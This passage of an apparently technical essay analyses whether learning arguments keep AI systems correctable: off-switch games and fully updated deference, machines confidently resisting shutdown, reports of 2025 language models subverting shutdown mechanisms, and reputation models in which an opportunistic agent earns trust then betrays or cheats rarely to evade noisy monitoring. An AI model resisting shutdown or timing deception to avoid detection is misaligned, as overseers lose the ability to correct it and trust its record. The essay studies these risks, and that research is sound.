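Yudkowsky raised a broader objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a machine considers three sets of human values equally likely, and no outcome is good under more than one. People pursuing their real values would achieve 60 percent of what is possible. The machine would achieve 100 percent if it pursued the right set and nothing if it pursued a wrong one. If it acted immediately, it would achieve 33 percent on average, so it should prefer to be switched off and leave matters to people.

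But the machine has a third option, which is to avoid shutdown, study people until it is 95 percent sure which set is right, and then act. By its own estimate, that is worth 95 percent. If it can foresee that it will learn, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

If designers made the machine believe that it could learn nothing more about people's values from their behaviour, it would also learn nothing from their decision to press the off switch. Since no evidence could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the possibilities and act as if it had one fixed goal.

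This problem doesn't arise in the one-round game, because a machine that is switched off loses only the chance to take the action it proposed. With 100 rounds, a machine that proposes an action worth −1 and is told "switch off" has 99 rounds left to find an action worth 1, so it has a reason to stay on. Letting the person answer "wait" helps, because the machine can then infer from "switch off" that she sees nothing worthwhile for it to do, although it must still trust her judgement on that point.

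Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to study people, but it is certain that it should make paperclips. Uncertainty protects people only if it covers whatever the designers got wrong, which in this example is the goal of making paperclips.

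### Confident and wrong

A common reply is that a machine that has learned the right values doesn't need to defer. This is correct if the machine's prior and its model of people are accurate, because its probabilities then match how often things actually happen. Of the actions it judges as in the last row of the table, only about 3 in 100,000 are harmful, so asking about every one might leave people worse off than not asking.

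In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result for a machine that receives an order at each step. If the person isn't perfectly rational, a machine that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. People who make more mistakes provide noisier evidence, so the machine learns more slowly but can eventually improve more on their orders.

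The reply fails if the machine is wrong, because the formula for the gain doesn't depend on whether m is close to the truth. Suppose the action is really worth −1, but a fault in how the machine interprets people adds 2 to every reading. The machine's estimate settles at 1, and its reason to ask disappears as quickly as in the table.

The machine's stated uncertainty must therefore shrink no faster than its actual error, but still fast enough for the machine to be useful. The example fails this requirement because the stated uncertainty falls like 1/√n while the error stays at 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, and that extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

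The decay of the gain and fully updated deference can affect even a machine with accurate beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine that is confidently wrong. In its example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, depending on her values, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the machine counts the −50 as +54. A machine with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person's values are, so it ignores her instruction to shut down even if it is completely unsure what she values. The error and the harmful case coincide 5 percent of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

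Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the machine has the correct posterior, whereas this machine's beliefs won't converge to the truth. If the machine is hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions, the person can get a positive expected result. For example, she gets 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the machine starts the risky one instead. But if the faulty machine can bypass the state in which the button works, the expected result is negative again.

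Milli and colleagues simulated a less obvious error, in which the machine's model leaves out some of the features that matter to the person. The machine then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features instead, the machine obeyed more and still learned the right preferences. They also tested a safeguard in which the machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each order separately. If the model can't, the machine keeps obeying. The safeguard improved results when features were missing, but it can't reveal a missing feature that didn't affect those ten orders.

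### Can designers keep the machine unsure?

The results on extra features support giving the machine a broad prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines whether designers could go further and choose priors that favour deferring. Broadening the prior does little on its own, though. In the normal example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 counts as much as one observation. Widening it to 10 reduces that to a hundredth of an observation, which delays the machine's confidence by less than one observation.

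A prior that keeps some probability on catastrophes works better, since the gain from asking a person is the average loss avoided. If the action has an expected value of 1, a one in a million chance of losing a million units adds 1 to that gain. Harmless experience may not reduce this chance, for the same reason that it doesn't count against the hypothesis "safe until day N". This was a weakness in the first section, but it is useful here. However, the machine would have to ask about every action it suspected could be catastrophic, and the person would have to recognise the catastrophe in the proposal.

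Designers could also make the machine allow for a consistent bias in people's readings. If it gives this bias a standard deviation of 0.5, then s never falls much below 0.5 and the gain stays at about 0.004. This works only if the veto doesn't share the bias, because a veto based on the same mistaken judgement as the person's earlier behaviour gives the machine no new information. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's objection.

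Neth argues that specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function. The off-switch argument was appealing because designers wouldn't have to get either exactly right.

Another reply is that people's values change, so the machine never finishes learning. Assistance games usually leave this out, but the example can easily include it. If U drifts by about 0.1 between observations, s levels off at about 0.32 and the gain at 0.00009. If it drifts by about 0.3, the gain levels off at roughly 0.01. Changing values therefore preserve a useful incentive only if they change quickly or asking takes very little effort. The machine must also expect the change, because if it assumes values are fixed, it will grow confident about the old ones.

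### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a machine that knows a person's values may have a reason to consult her when she knows facts about the world that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this in a footnote. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that private information on the machine's side can give it a reason not to consult her.

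In their example, a machine has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to veto on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the machine acts without asking when it has old code, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2.

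In general, if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions. When each side knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less. A person's private knowledge therefore gives the machine a reason to defer that remains as it learns her values, as long as it doesn't also learn the facts she knows.

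*Human Control* (2023) proves a shutdown guarantee for assistance games, but one of its conditions is that the machine knows what the person has observed. This knowledge helps the machine predict when she would want it off, but also leaves it with less to learn by asking her.

### Does value learning converge by construction?

Some advocates of value learning claim that it converges to full alignment by construction. The machine starts from the premise that it should act on human values but doesn't fully know them, so it keeps learning about them in a roughly Bayesian way. These advocates argue that it will reach the right answer as long as its prior isn't badly wrong, and that language models would provide a good prior because they already contain a lot of information about what people value.

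A large number of possible goals does not prevent fast learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled assistance games to about 10^400 possible goals in a Minecraft-like environment. If each goal has equal prior weight w, the bound ln(1/w) on total prediction error is only about 921 nats.

But that bound assumes realizability, and it limits only errors in predicting what people do. As with reward models, different values can lead to the same choices. In the model of the error-prone person, the chance of approval depends only on the ratio U/β, so an action worth 1 to one person gets the same approval rate as an action worth 2 to someone with twice the β. An action worth −1 to someone who systematically chose against their own interests would also get that rate. The machine rules out this last case by assuming that people are at least roughly rational, and observing more approvals can't test that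 assumption.

Learning can also stop early when the prior and the model are both correct. If asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the machine in the table stops asking after three observations, when it still assigns a 4 percent probability to the action being harmful. In the off-switch game, the person's response is the only source of information, so a machine that is wrong when it stops asking is never corrected. A better prior shortens the learning but also makes the machine stop asking sooner.

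The machine converges on whatever its prior and its rule for interpreting evidence define as human values. Yudkowsky expects that any prior people currently know how to write down would lead far from what they want. The machine would then resist changes to its prior much as it would resist changes to a fixed goal. The claim that the machine converges on human values by construction therefore holds only if designers have already given it the right definition of those values and the right model of people, and it keeps receiving informative data. Off-switch arguments are supposed to cover the case in which designers get the definition or the model wrong.

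### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Several recent proposals avoid the rate assumption by giving the machine a reason to accept correction whatever it believes. Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions lexical priority, so no benefit from the machine's other tasks can justify disobeying them. A finite penalty for disobedience wouldn't be enough, because a machine could become confident enough that its task was worth more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate objectives in strict order. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead focuses on when a person should check the machine, and doesn't require the machine to learn that person's preferences.

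Designers would have to build such a priority into the machine, and stating it may not be enough. In shutdown tests that Benavoli and colleagues describe, several language models from 2025 subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over users' messages, made most of the models more likely to resist.

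A strict priority also requires designers to decide in advance whose instructions count. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A car that always obeyed its off switch would stop if the toddler pressed it.

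## Learning another agent's strategy or character

In the off-switch game, a machine learns about a person whose values stay the same. When two agents learn about each other, each may change its behaviour because of what it learns, so what the other is trying to learn may change too. Some arguments about AI systems assume that this learning succeeds. One is that agents from different developers will deal with each other stably once each knows what to expect from the others. Another is that an overseer can tell from an agent's record whether to trust it. In both cases, the learner draws on the other agent's past actions and must learn enough from them before a wrong forecast would first do serious damage.

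### When rational players learn to predict each other

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave the main positive result in 1993. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every action. A strategy is a rule for what to do after every possible history. Each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it.

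Kalai and Lehrer proved that after some finite time, the players forecast each other's actions accurately and play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem. Once forecasts are nearly right, each player responds almost optimally to what the others do, so play is close to an equilibrium.

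The theorem assumes that each player's belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a weighted average of P, the true distribution over the course of play, and another distribution, with a positive weight λ on P. (Absolute continuity, which is slightly weaker, is also enough.) This λ plays the same role as the prior weight w in the first section, so a player's forecasts have a total expected KL error of at most ln(1/λ). If λ is one in a million, this limit is 13.8 nats, and the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most about 690. As before, the bound doesn't determine when those forecasts occur.

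The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the condition. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider players who expect each other to use a strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best response to such a belief is also a strategy of this form, so players who give all these strategies some probability have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

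If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, the list no longer contains the best response. A player who has defected against a possible tit-for-tat opponent may want to cooperate again to repair the relationship, and no strategy on the original list does that. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

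### What the record leaves out

Even a large grain of truth guarantees accurate forecasts only along the path play actually takes. Suppose a player in this prisoner's dilemma values each round 10 percent less than the one before. The player believes there is a 60 percent chance that the other player would answer any defection by defecting forever, and a 40 percent chance that the other would cooperate whatever happened. Cooperating forever is worth 30. Defecting forever would be worth 14 against the first type and 50 against the second, or 28.4 on average, so the player cooperates.

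Now suppose the other player really would cooperate whatever happened. The first player gave this strategy a prior weight of 40 percent, and that weight never changes, because both types cooperate as long as nobody defects. The first player's forecasts all come true. Play also exactly matches an equilibrium between players who would retaliate, even though the other player would not.

An agent might behave well for years because it overestimates how closely people are watching. Its overseers would predict its behaviour almost perfectly, but their record would contain no evidence about what it would do if it learned how few of its actions anyone checks. Merging gives them accurate forecasts under the conditions they have maintained, but they don't learn the agent's whole strategy.

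### Beliefs that exclude the opponent's best response

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, pointed out an obstacle to using Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to explain how players reach equilibrium. Nachbar (2003) then proved a more general version of the 1996 result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005.

An AI system hides a shortcut in one of two files, and a reviewer has time to check only one. The reviewer wins by picking the same file as the system, and otherwise the system wins. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Suppose each side believes that the other picks the first file with some fixed but unknown probability. Each could learn that probability if the other did choose this way. But each side's best response is to pick whichever file currently looks better, which changes with the record of past choices.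 So neither side chooses with a fixed probability, though each is certain that the other does. Nachbar likens this to both players being sure that they are the cleverer of the two.

Nachbar proved that richer beliefs don't remove the problem. For a large class of games, no set of anticipated strategies can satisfy three conditions together:

1. Learnability: if both players use strategies in the set, each learns to predict the other's play.
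2. Consistency: each player has a best response to its own belief within the set.
3. Diversity: the set is rich enough to include certain simple variations on its members.

In the proof, every rule the reviewer might follow has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", a hiding rule that works out which file the reviewer will check and uses the other one. If the reviewer learned to predict this opponent, it would see that its own rule was a mistake and drop it. The diversity condition requires the reviewer's beliefs to include the evil twin, so the reviewer can't be following an optimal rule. The 2003 version extends the result to players who randomise and who optimise only approximately.

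The class consists of games in which committing to one action guarantees a player less than they could get by knowing the odds of each of the opponent's actions and responding to them. In matching pennies, a single action guarantees nothing, but a player who knows the opponent's odds can win at least half the time.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong. Players need to learn only the play that optimising opponents would produce, which may exclude an evil twin because it can hurt itself as well as its victim. In a coordination game, where both players do well only by coordinating their choices, no optimising opponent would keep preventing this. Norman shows that under the weaker condition, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many such games even with diverse beliefs. In matching pennies,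 the evil twin gains from its behaviour, so the obstacle to learning remains. The positive result therefore covers agents with a shared interest in understanding each other, but not a system that gains by being unpredictable to its reviewer.

No choice of prior gets around this entirely, because for every learner there is some behaviour that it can't learn to predict, as the first section showed. Noguchi described the sets of strategies that a player can learn. Roughly, every strategy in such a set must follow regularities that the player could list one by one in advance. One such set contains all strategies that depend only on a fixed number of the most recent rounds, however large that number is.

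### Rational players who never learn

Nachbar's result assumes limits on what players can believe. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result that holds for every belief, every learning rule and any degree of patience, but requires players to be unsure of each other's payoffs. Before the game starts, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff, and each player sees only its own payoffs.

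In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets a prize that depends on how the pennies fell, such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake. Suppose player A is certain to play heads. If B predicts this, B plays tails, and if A predicts that, A would rather play tails too. No pair of definite choices is stable when both players predict accurately, so at least one player must be randomising. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value.

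Suppose the record leads B to expect heads with probability 0.127. B randomises only if, under that forecast, its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many records are possible, so B could hold only finitely many forecasts. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of these forecasts makes the two expected payoffs equal is zero. So both players choose definite actions, and at least one of them forecasts badly.

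This argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. With probability one, some player's average squared forecasting error never goes to zero, and play doesn't approach equilibrium. More data can't help, because each player's forecast changes what the other does.

The failure is less serious for an overseer than it sounds. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see regular behaviour on average, even though the players can't predict each other. A reviewer can also do well without predicting anything. If it randomises and keeps its regret to the order of √T, it finds the shortcut in about half the rounds or more, because always checking the better of the two files would have found it in at least half.

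Players who aren't perfectly rational can also avoid the theorem's conclusion. In 2003 Foster and Young described players whose responses are slightly random, and who test their hypotheses about each other and discard those that fail. Such players spend nearly all their time close to equilibrium. But Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that if each player at first knows only its own payoffs, the number of rounds needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, whatever rule they use. Suitable regret-minimising players can approach correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion, in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially.

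### How far from equilibrium?

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must come to resemble an exact equilibrium or only an approximate one. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, used a six-player example to show that it need not resemble an exact one. Every belief in the example contains a grain of truth, yet an observer with an infinite record of play could distinguish it with certainty from play in any exact equilibrium.

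In certain rare rounds, four of the players wrongly give a tiny probability, δ³, to one action of a fifth player. This small error supports a much larger one in their own behaviour, since each of the four plays "left" with probability 1/2 + δ. Levy makes δ shrink from one rare round to the next at a rate that keeps the sum of the δ³ terms finite, which preserves the grain of truth, but makes the sum of the δ² terms infinite. The δ² sum measures the evidence that play isn't an exact equilibrium.

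Evidence that is infinite in total can still accumulate extremely slowly. Suppose δ is 0.0001/√n in the nth rare round, which the proof allows if players value each round half as much as the one before. A million rare rounds then yield about a millionth of a nat of evidence against an equilibrium in which the four players choose at even odds. For any real deployment, the approximate equilibrium that Kalai and Lehrer promised would do just as well. Levy's payoffs are also highly unusual, and he left open whether ordinary games allow the same behaviour. The results of Nachbar and of Foster and Young matter more in practice, because in those results the forecasts themselves are wrong.

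### A class that contains its own best responses

For more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, game theorists knew only small sets of strategies with a grain of truth. Large sets are difficult to construct because a player who simulates an opponent who simulates the player never finishes. Leike and colleagues constructed a large set that includes every computable strategy by giving all players access to a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle.

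A program could query the oracle about which output the program is more likely to produce and then produce the other one, which would make any fixed answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability equals p, the threshold in the query. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and either answer is acceptable.

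Programs with access to the oracle can compute best responses to beliefs about the strategies of other such programs, so players' beliefs can give positive probability to each other's actual strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) completed the proof that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach an approximate equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game, including matching pennies.

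They also explain how this is consistent with the negative results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that every randomised strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart in the set, but the oracle's class includes randomised strategies without one. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, and a countable class of programs can't represent them all. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so players do randomise.

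If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time. The second could do better by playing tails more often, but its prior gives a very high probability to a world in which any departure from its routine ends all rewards forever. It never tests this belief, for much the same reason the cooperating player in the earlier example never tested its opponent.

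Players who explore more do converge. They can explore by Thompson sampling, in which a player acts on one randomly chosen hypothesis at a time, like Kosoy's learner in the section on imitation. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing an approximately best response goes to one, even if they didn't know at first that other players existed. In practice, such exploration is risky because some of the actions a player tries may be irreversible.

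Neither paper gives a rate for this convergence. The bound on total error from the first section still applies to Bayesian players in a known repeated game. If an opponent's strategy has a prior weight of 2^-10,000, the bound allows about 350,000 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1. This is a count of rounds and doesn't measure computing time. The players need the oracle in every round, and a program can only approximate it by making a series of guesses that eventually settle, with no way to tell when they have. Wyeth and colleagues add that the assumption that all players share the same oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it may be less far-fetched for members of a common culture.

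### The price of a reputation

An overseer may not need to learn an agent's full strategy if it can learn whether the agent is trustworthy. Theory does give explicit numbers for this kind of learning. In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed reputation in a game between one long-lived agent and a series of observers who each deal with it once but see its whole record. The observers think the agent may be a committed type that always takes a certain action, such as acting honestly.

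Suppose the observers start with a 1 percent belief that the agent is committed to always acting honestly. Each observer trusts the agent only if q, the probability they give to its next act being honest, is at least 0.9. A committed agent acts honestly with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule, seeing an honest act multiplies the belief that the agent is committed by 1/q. This factor is never below 1, so honest acts never lower the belief. When an observer does not trust the agent, q is less than 0.9 and the factor is greater than 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

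The belief starts at 0.01 and can't exceed 1. If the agent always acts honestly, the number of doubts k must therefore satisfy 0.01 × (1/0.9)^k ≤ 1, so k is at most ln(0.01)/ln(0.9), or about 43.7. Observers can doubt the agent at most 43 times. The table gives this maximum for other cases.

| Prior belief in the committed type | Trust at 0.9 | Trust at 0.99 | Trust at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43 | 458 | 4,602 |
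| 1 in 1,000,000 | 131 | 1,374 | 13,808 |

Making the prior 10,000 times smaller only triples the number of doubts, whereas requiring ten times as much certainty increases the number about tenfold. The doubts can come at any time. But suppose an agent earns 1 when trusted and 0 when doubted, and values each round 0.1 percent less than the one before. Even if 43 doubts came at the start, the agent would keep about 96 percent of the value of constant trust.

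The calculation uses only the agent's actions, so it applies equally to an agent of the other type that acts honestly for as long as this benefits it. Such an agent can gain trust with at most 43 honest acts under suspicion. If it loses one unit by each of these acts, any later betrayal that gains it more than 43 units is worthwhile, ignoring discounting. Software that completes thousands of small tasks an hour could perform these acts in a minute. Because 43 is a maximum, the bound protects honest agents from endless suspicion but doesn't guarantee observers that a dishonest one has given anything up.

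An agent can gain trust without giving anything up, because trust depends on predicting its behaviour rather than judging its character. Suppose the observers think that even opportunists act honestly 95 percent of the time when little is at stake. They then expect the agent to be honest about 95 percent of the time and trust it at once, even though they still put the probability that it is committed to honesty at 1 percent. Raising that probability to 90 percent would take 133 honest acts in a row. If they think that opportunists always behave well until the stakes are high, no number of honest acts in small matters will raise it, as with the models in the section on imitation that agreed until it mattered.

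### When observers see only noisy signals

Observers often can't tell for certain whether an act was honest. Olivier Gossner showed in 2011 that a version of the bound still holds, stated in terms of relative entropy (KL divergence). If the agent always acts honestly, the expected total divergence between the signals it produces and the signals observers predict is at most ln(1/μ), where μ is their prior belief in the committed type. This is the mixture bound from the first section, applied to character. For a prior of 1 percent, it equals 4.6 nats. Without noise, each time observers give honesty less than a 90 percent chance adds more than ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, so this can happen at most 43 times, as before.

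Now suppose an honest act looks honest 90 percent of the time, and a dishonest one does so 30 percent of the time. An observer who expects honesty with probability 0.9 predicts an honest-looking signal with probability 0.84, while a consistently honest agent produces one with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.015 nats, so the limit rises from 43 doubts to an expected 305. If dishonest acts look honest 80 percent of the time, it rises to about 8,800, so an honest agent can be doubted many more times when monitoring is poor.

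Noisy monitoring tempts agents with good reputations to cheat. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that under such monitoring, an opportunist can't keep a false reputation for honesty forever. Their result assumes that no single signal settles what the agent did, that the long-run frequencies of signals do reveal it, and that constant honesty wouldn't be an equilibrium if everyone knew the agent's type. If observers were nearly convinced that an opportunist was honest, one more bad signal would barely change their minds, so the opportunist would gain by cheating occasionally. Its signals would then differ on average from an honest agent's, and observers would eventually work out that it was an opportunist.

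Observers who eventually identify a dishonest agent can take a long time to do so. Suppose each round gives them a signal that looks honest 90 percent of the time when the agent acts honestly and 30 percent of the time when it cheats. They want to tell an agent that is always honest from one that cheats at a known, fixed rate. If the agent cheats in one round in 20, they need about 1,500 rounds to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is the cheating kind, and it cheats about 75 times before then. If it cheats in one round in 200, they need about 139,000 rounds, and it cheats about 700 times. The agent that cheats a tenth as often therefore cheats about nine times as much in total before observers reach those odds.

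The 2004 theorem doesn't give a date by which the reputation must fade. In 2007 the same researchers showed that, for a given game and level of patience, a single deadline applies to every equilibrium. They proved only that this deadline exists, not when it falls, and it can be later for more patient agents. An overseer therefore knows that a false reputation will eventually fail, but has no date to plan around.

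An agent with private information may also benefit from slowing the learning down. *The game for the speed of convergence in repeated games of incomplete information* (2002) studies zero-sum games in which only one side knows the true payoffs. The informed side's average payoff per round stays above its long-run level while its secret is useful, so it benefits if the difference shrinks slowly, and its opponent benefits if it shrinks quickly. In the games where it shrinks most slowly, the difference after n rounds is on the order of 1/√n. Ignoring constants, an informed agent can gain an extra 100 units in total over 10,000 rounds and an extra 1,000 over a million. The rates in the first section are for data that don't depend on the learner, but this agent chooses what its opponent sees.

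### Shaping the other side's learning

Some researchers treat another agent's learning as something to steer. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2018), Jakob Foerster and co-authors trained agents that account for how their actions change what another agent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents mostly learned strategies like tit-for-tat and cooperated. This supports the hopeful safety argument that self-interested AI systems could teach each other to cooperate.

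An ordinary learner changes its own setting x in whichever direction raises its payoff V₁, treating the other agent's setting y as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one step of size η in the direction that raises its own payoff, V₂. It therefore follows

∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

The second derivative measures how a change in x alters the direction of the other agent's next step. Multiplying it by ∂V₁/∂y gives the resulting effect on the first agent's payoff. The argument thus explicitly assumes that the other agent learns at rate η, that its next step is small, and that it doesn't try to shape anyone in return.

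When two LOLA agents play each other, both make this last assumption, and both are wrong. Alistair Letcher and co-authors showed the consequences in 2019 with a game in which two agents each claim part of a common resource. Agent 1's payoff is 2x − (x + y)², and agent 2's is 2y − (x + y)². Ordinary learners stop when their claims add up to 1, which gives a combined payoff of 0. A LOLA agent claims more because it expects the other to back down. If both do this, they stop when their claims add up to 1/(1 − 2η). With η at 0.1, the total claim is 1.25 and the combined payoff is −0.625. With η at 0.25, the total claim is 2 and the combined payoff is −4.

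If only one agent shapes and the other is an ordinary learner, the shaper's claim grows without limit in this simple model, and the learner keeps giving way. If the other agent isn't learning and has claimed 0.5, the shaper claims 0.75 and gets −0.06 instead of the 0 it would have got by also claiming 0.5. The method therefore exploits an ordinary learner, does worse than it could against an agent that doesn't learn, and can hurt both sides when they are equally sophisticated. Mutual shaping can also turn out well, as the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma shows, so the outcome depends on the game.

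Letcher and co-authors proposed weakening the shaping term whenever it works against ordinary learning, which restores convergence to stable points. The original method gave each agent a false picture of how the other learns, but correcting that picture is not enough for a good outcome. In 2022, Timon Willi and co-authors trained update rules that predict each other correctly, and proved that even these can move agents away from stable points.

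In 2022, Chris Lu and co-authors removed the need to know the other agent's learning rule. Their shaper plays against that agent for an entire training run, then starts again with a fresh copy, and gradually learns how to influence it. This replaces one assumption about pace with another, because the shaper needs many complete runs of the other agent's learning, and the other agent must forget everything between runs.

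Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi adapted this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their trained shapers steered other language-model agents into exploitable behaviour in competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, and improved joint results in cooperative ones. These were small repeated games with two options per move, so the results show that such influence is possible, but not how quickly it would work in open-ended interactions.

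A language-model agent also learns at more than one speed. It can adapt to a partner within one conversation, while its parameters may stay fixed for weeks until developers retrain it. Marissa Weis and co-authors used the faster process in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained sequence models, the broader family that includes language models, against a varied mix of partners without telling them how those partners learned. The models came to adapt to each partner within an episode, which first made them open to extortion. When these models trained against each other, each could gain by shaping the other's adaptation, and they moved toward cooperation.

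## Expecting people and models to agree because they share data

The agents in the previous section learn about each other by watching each other act. A person and a language model might instead come to agree because both learned from human writing what to expect of text. If their expectations have converged, the person can predict what the model will write without studying the model.

Johnston (2022) introduced a safety argument based on this idea in *When can a mimic surprise you?* and simplified it in a follow-up post, *Opinion merging for AI control*. The follow-up starts from what it calls the misjudgement problem. Someone plans to ask a powerful AI system to make them rich, imagines being rich, and likes the prospect. A better forecaster would see that the system might get the money in a way that makes the person's life worse, or might have learned to make money for someone else. The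 person goes ahead because their forecast differs from the better forecaster's. Johnston therefore looks for conditions under which the two forecasts would agree.

### The argument in five premises

1. A text has the same consequences whoever produced it.
2. The model writes by sampling from its own probability distribution over texts.
3. The person and the model both started with broad guesses about what text could be meaningful, and refined them in a roughly Bayesian way by learning from human language.
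4. Neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible.
5. They have learned from the same data, and from enough of it.

The last three premises are meant to satisfy the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so that the two distributions over text agree. The second premise then makes the person's expectations about text a forecast of the model's output as well. Given the first premise, the person only has to work out what that text would do.

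Johnston imagines a person who wants true statements from a model and can tell true from false with a 1 percent error rate in each direction. The person tunes the model to produce text that seems true. If half of human texts on some topic are true, then 99 percent of those that seem true to this person are true. But if only 1 percent of the model's texts were true, just half of those that seemed true would be, even though the person's judgement was equally good. The person needs to know what mixture of true and false texts the model produces, and agreement with the model would provide that knowledge.

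Tuning can leave the agreement intact. The ideal training described in the section on reward models multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. If the score records only whether a text seems true, all texts that seem true get the same factor. They become more common, but the share of them that is true stays the same. A graded score is riskier because it gives the largest factor to the few texts that seem truest, and the person may have seen hardly any of those.

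### From whole texts to two features

The fourth premise is hard to satisfy for whole texts, because designers would have to give a neural network starting guesses that allow the same possibilities as an infant's brain. Johnston considers whether any roughly brain-inspired design would be enough, and concludes that it wouldn't, because the predictions of models and people haven't precisely merged. Language models predicted the next word much better than people, but wrote long, correct and coherent texts less well than skilled writers. Models have since become better writers, but that doesn't mean their distribution over texts matches a person's. The mismatch also doesn't show which premise failed, since two learners who will eventually agree can still differ after any finite amount of data.

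Johnston therefore asks for agreement about simple features of a text, such as whether it looks right and whether it is true, instead of its exact wording. These two features have only four combinations, so a person can easily start with a belief that allows every possible mixture of them.

Learning such a mixture is also fast. If all mixtures are equally likely at first, the bound for Laplace's rule extends to four outcomes, and the total expected error over 1,000 labelled texts is at most about 19 nats, or 0.019 per text. This advantage disappears as the number of features grows, because twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations and a thousand texts would leave nearly all of them unseen. Johnston agrees that richer sets of features need a better theory.

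The figure of 19 nats also depends on the labelled texts coming from the model, or from a source with the same mixture. Reading human texts teaches a person how often human texts that look right are true, but the model's mixture may differ. In human writing, for example, a detailed reference is usually real. Johnston describes how GPT-3 answered his father's questions about economics with invented references, which his father spent a day trying to find.

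Someone also has to find out which texts are true. Johnston concedes that with enough such labels, developers could train a model to predict truth directly, without needing the person's sense of what looks right. He still sees some value in agreement because people rely on unstated expectations. For example, they may not penalise a model for causing psychological harm because they assume that ordinary text rarely does, and agreement would make that assumption safe.

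### When one side rules out what the other allows

Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require premise 4, even though it sounds like simple open-mindedness. When there are enough possibilities, every learner has to give some of them probability zero, and no general principle determines which.

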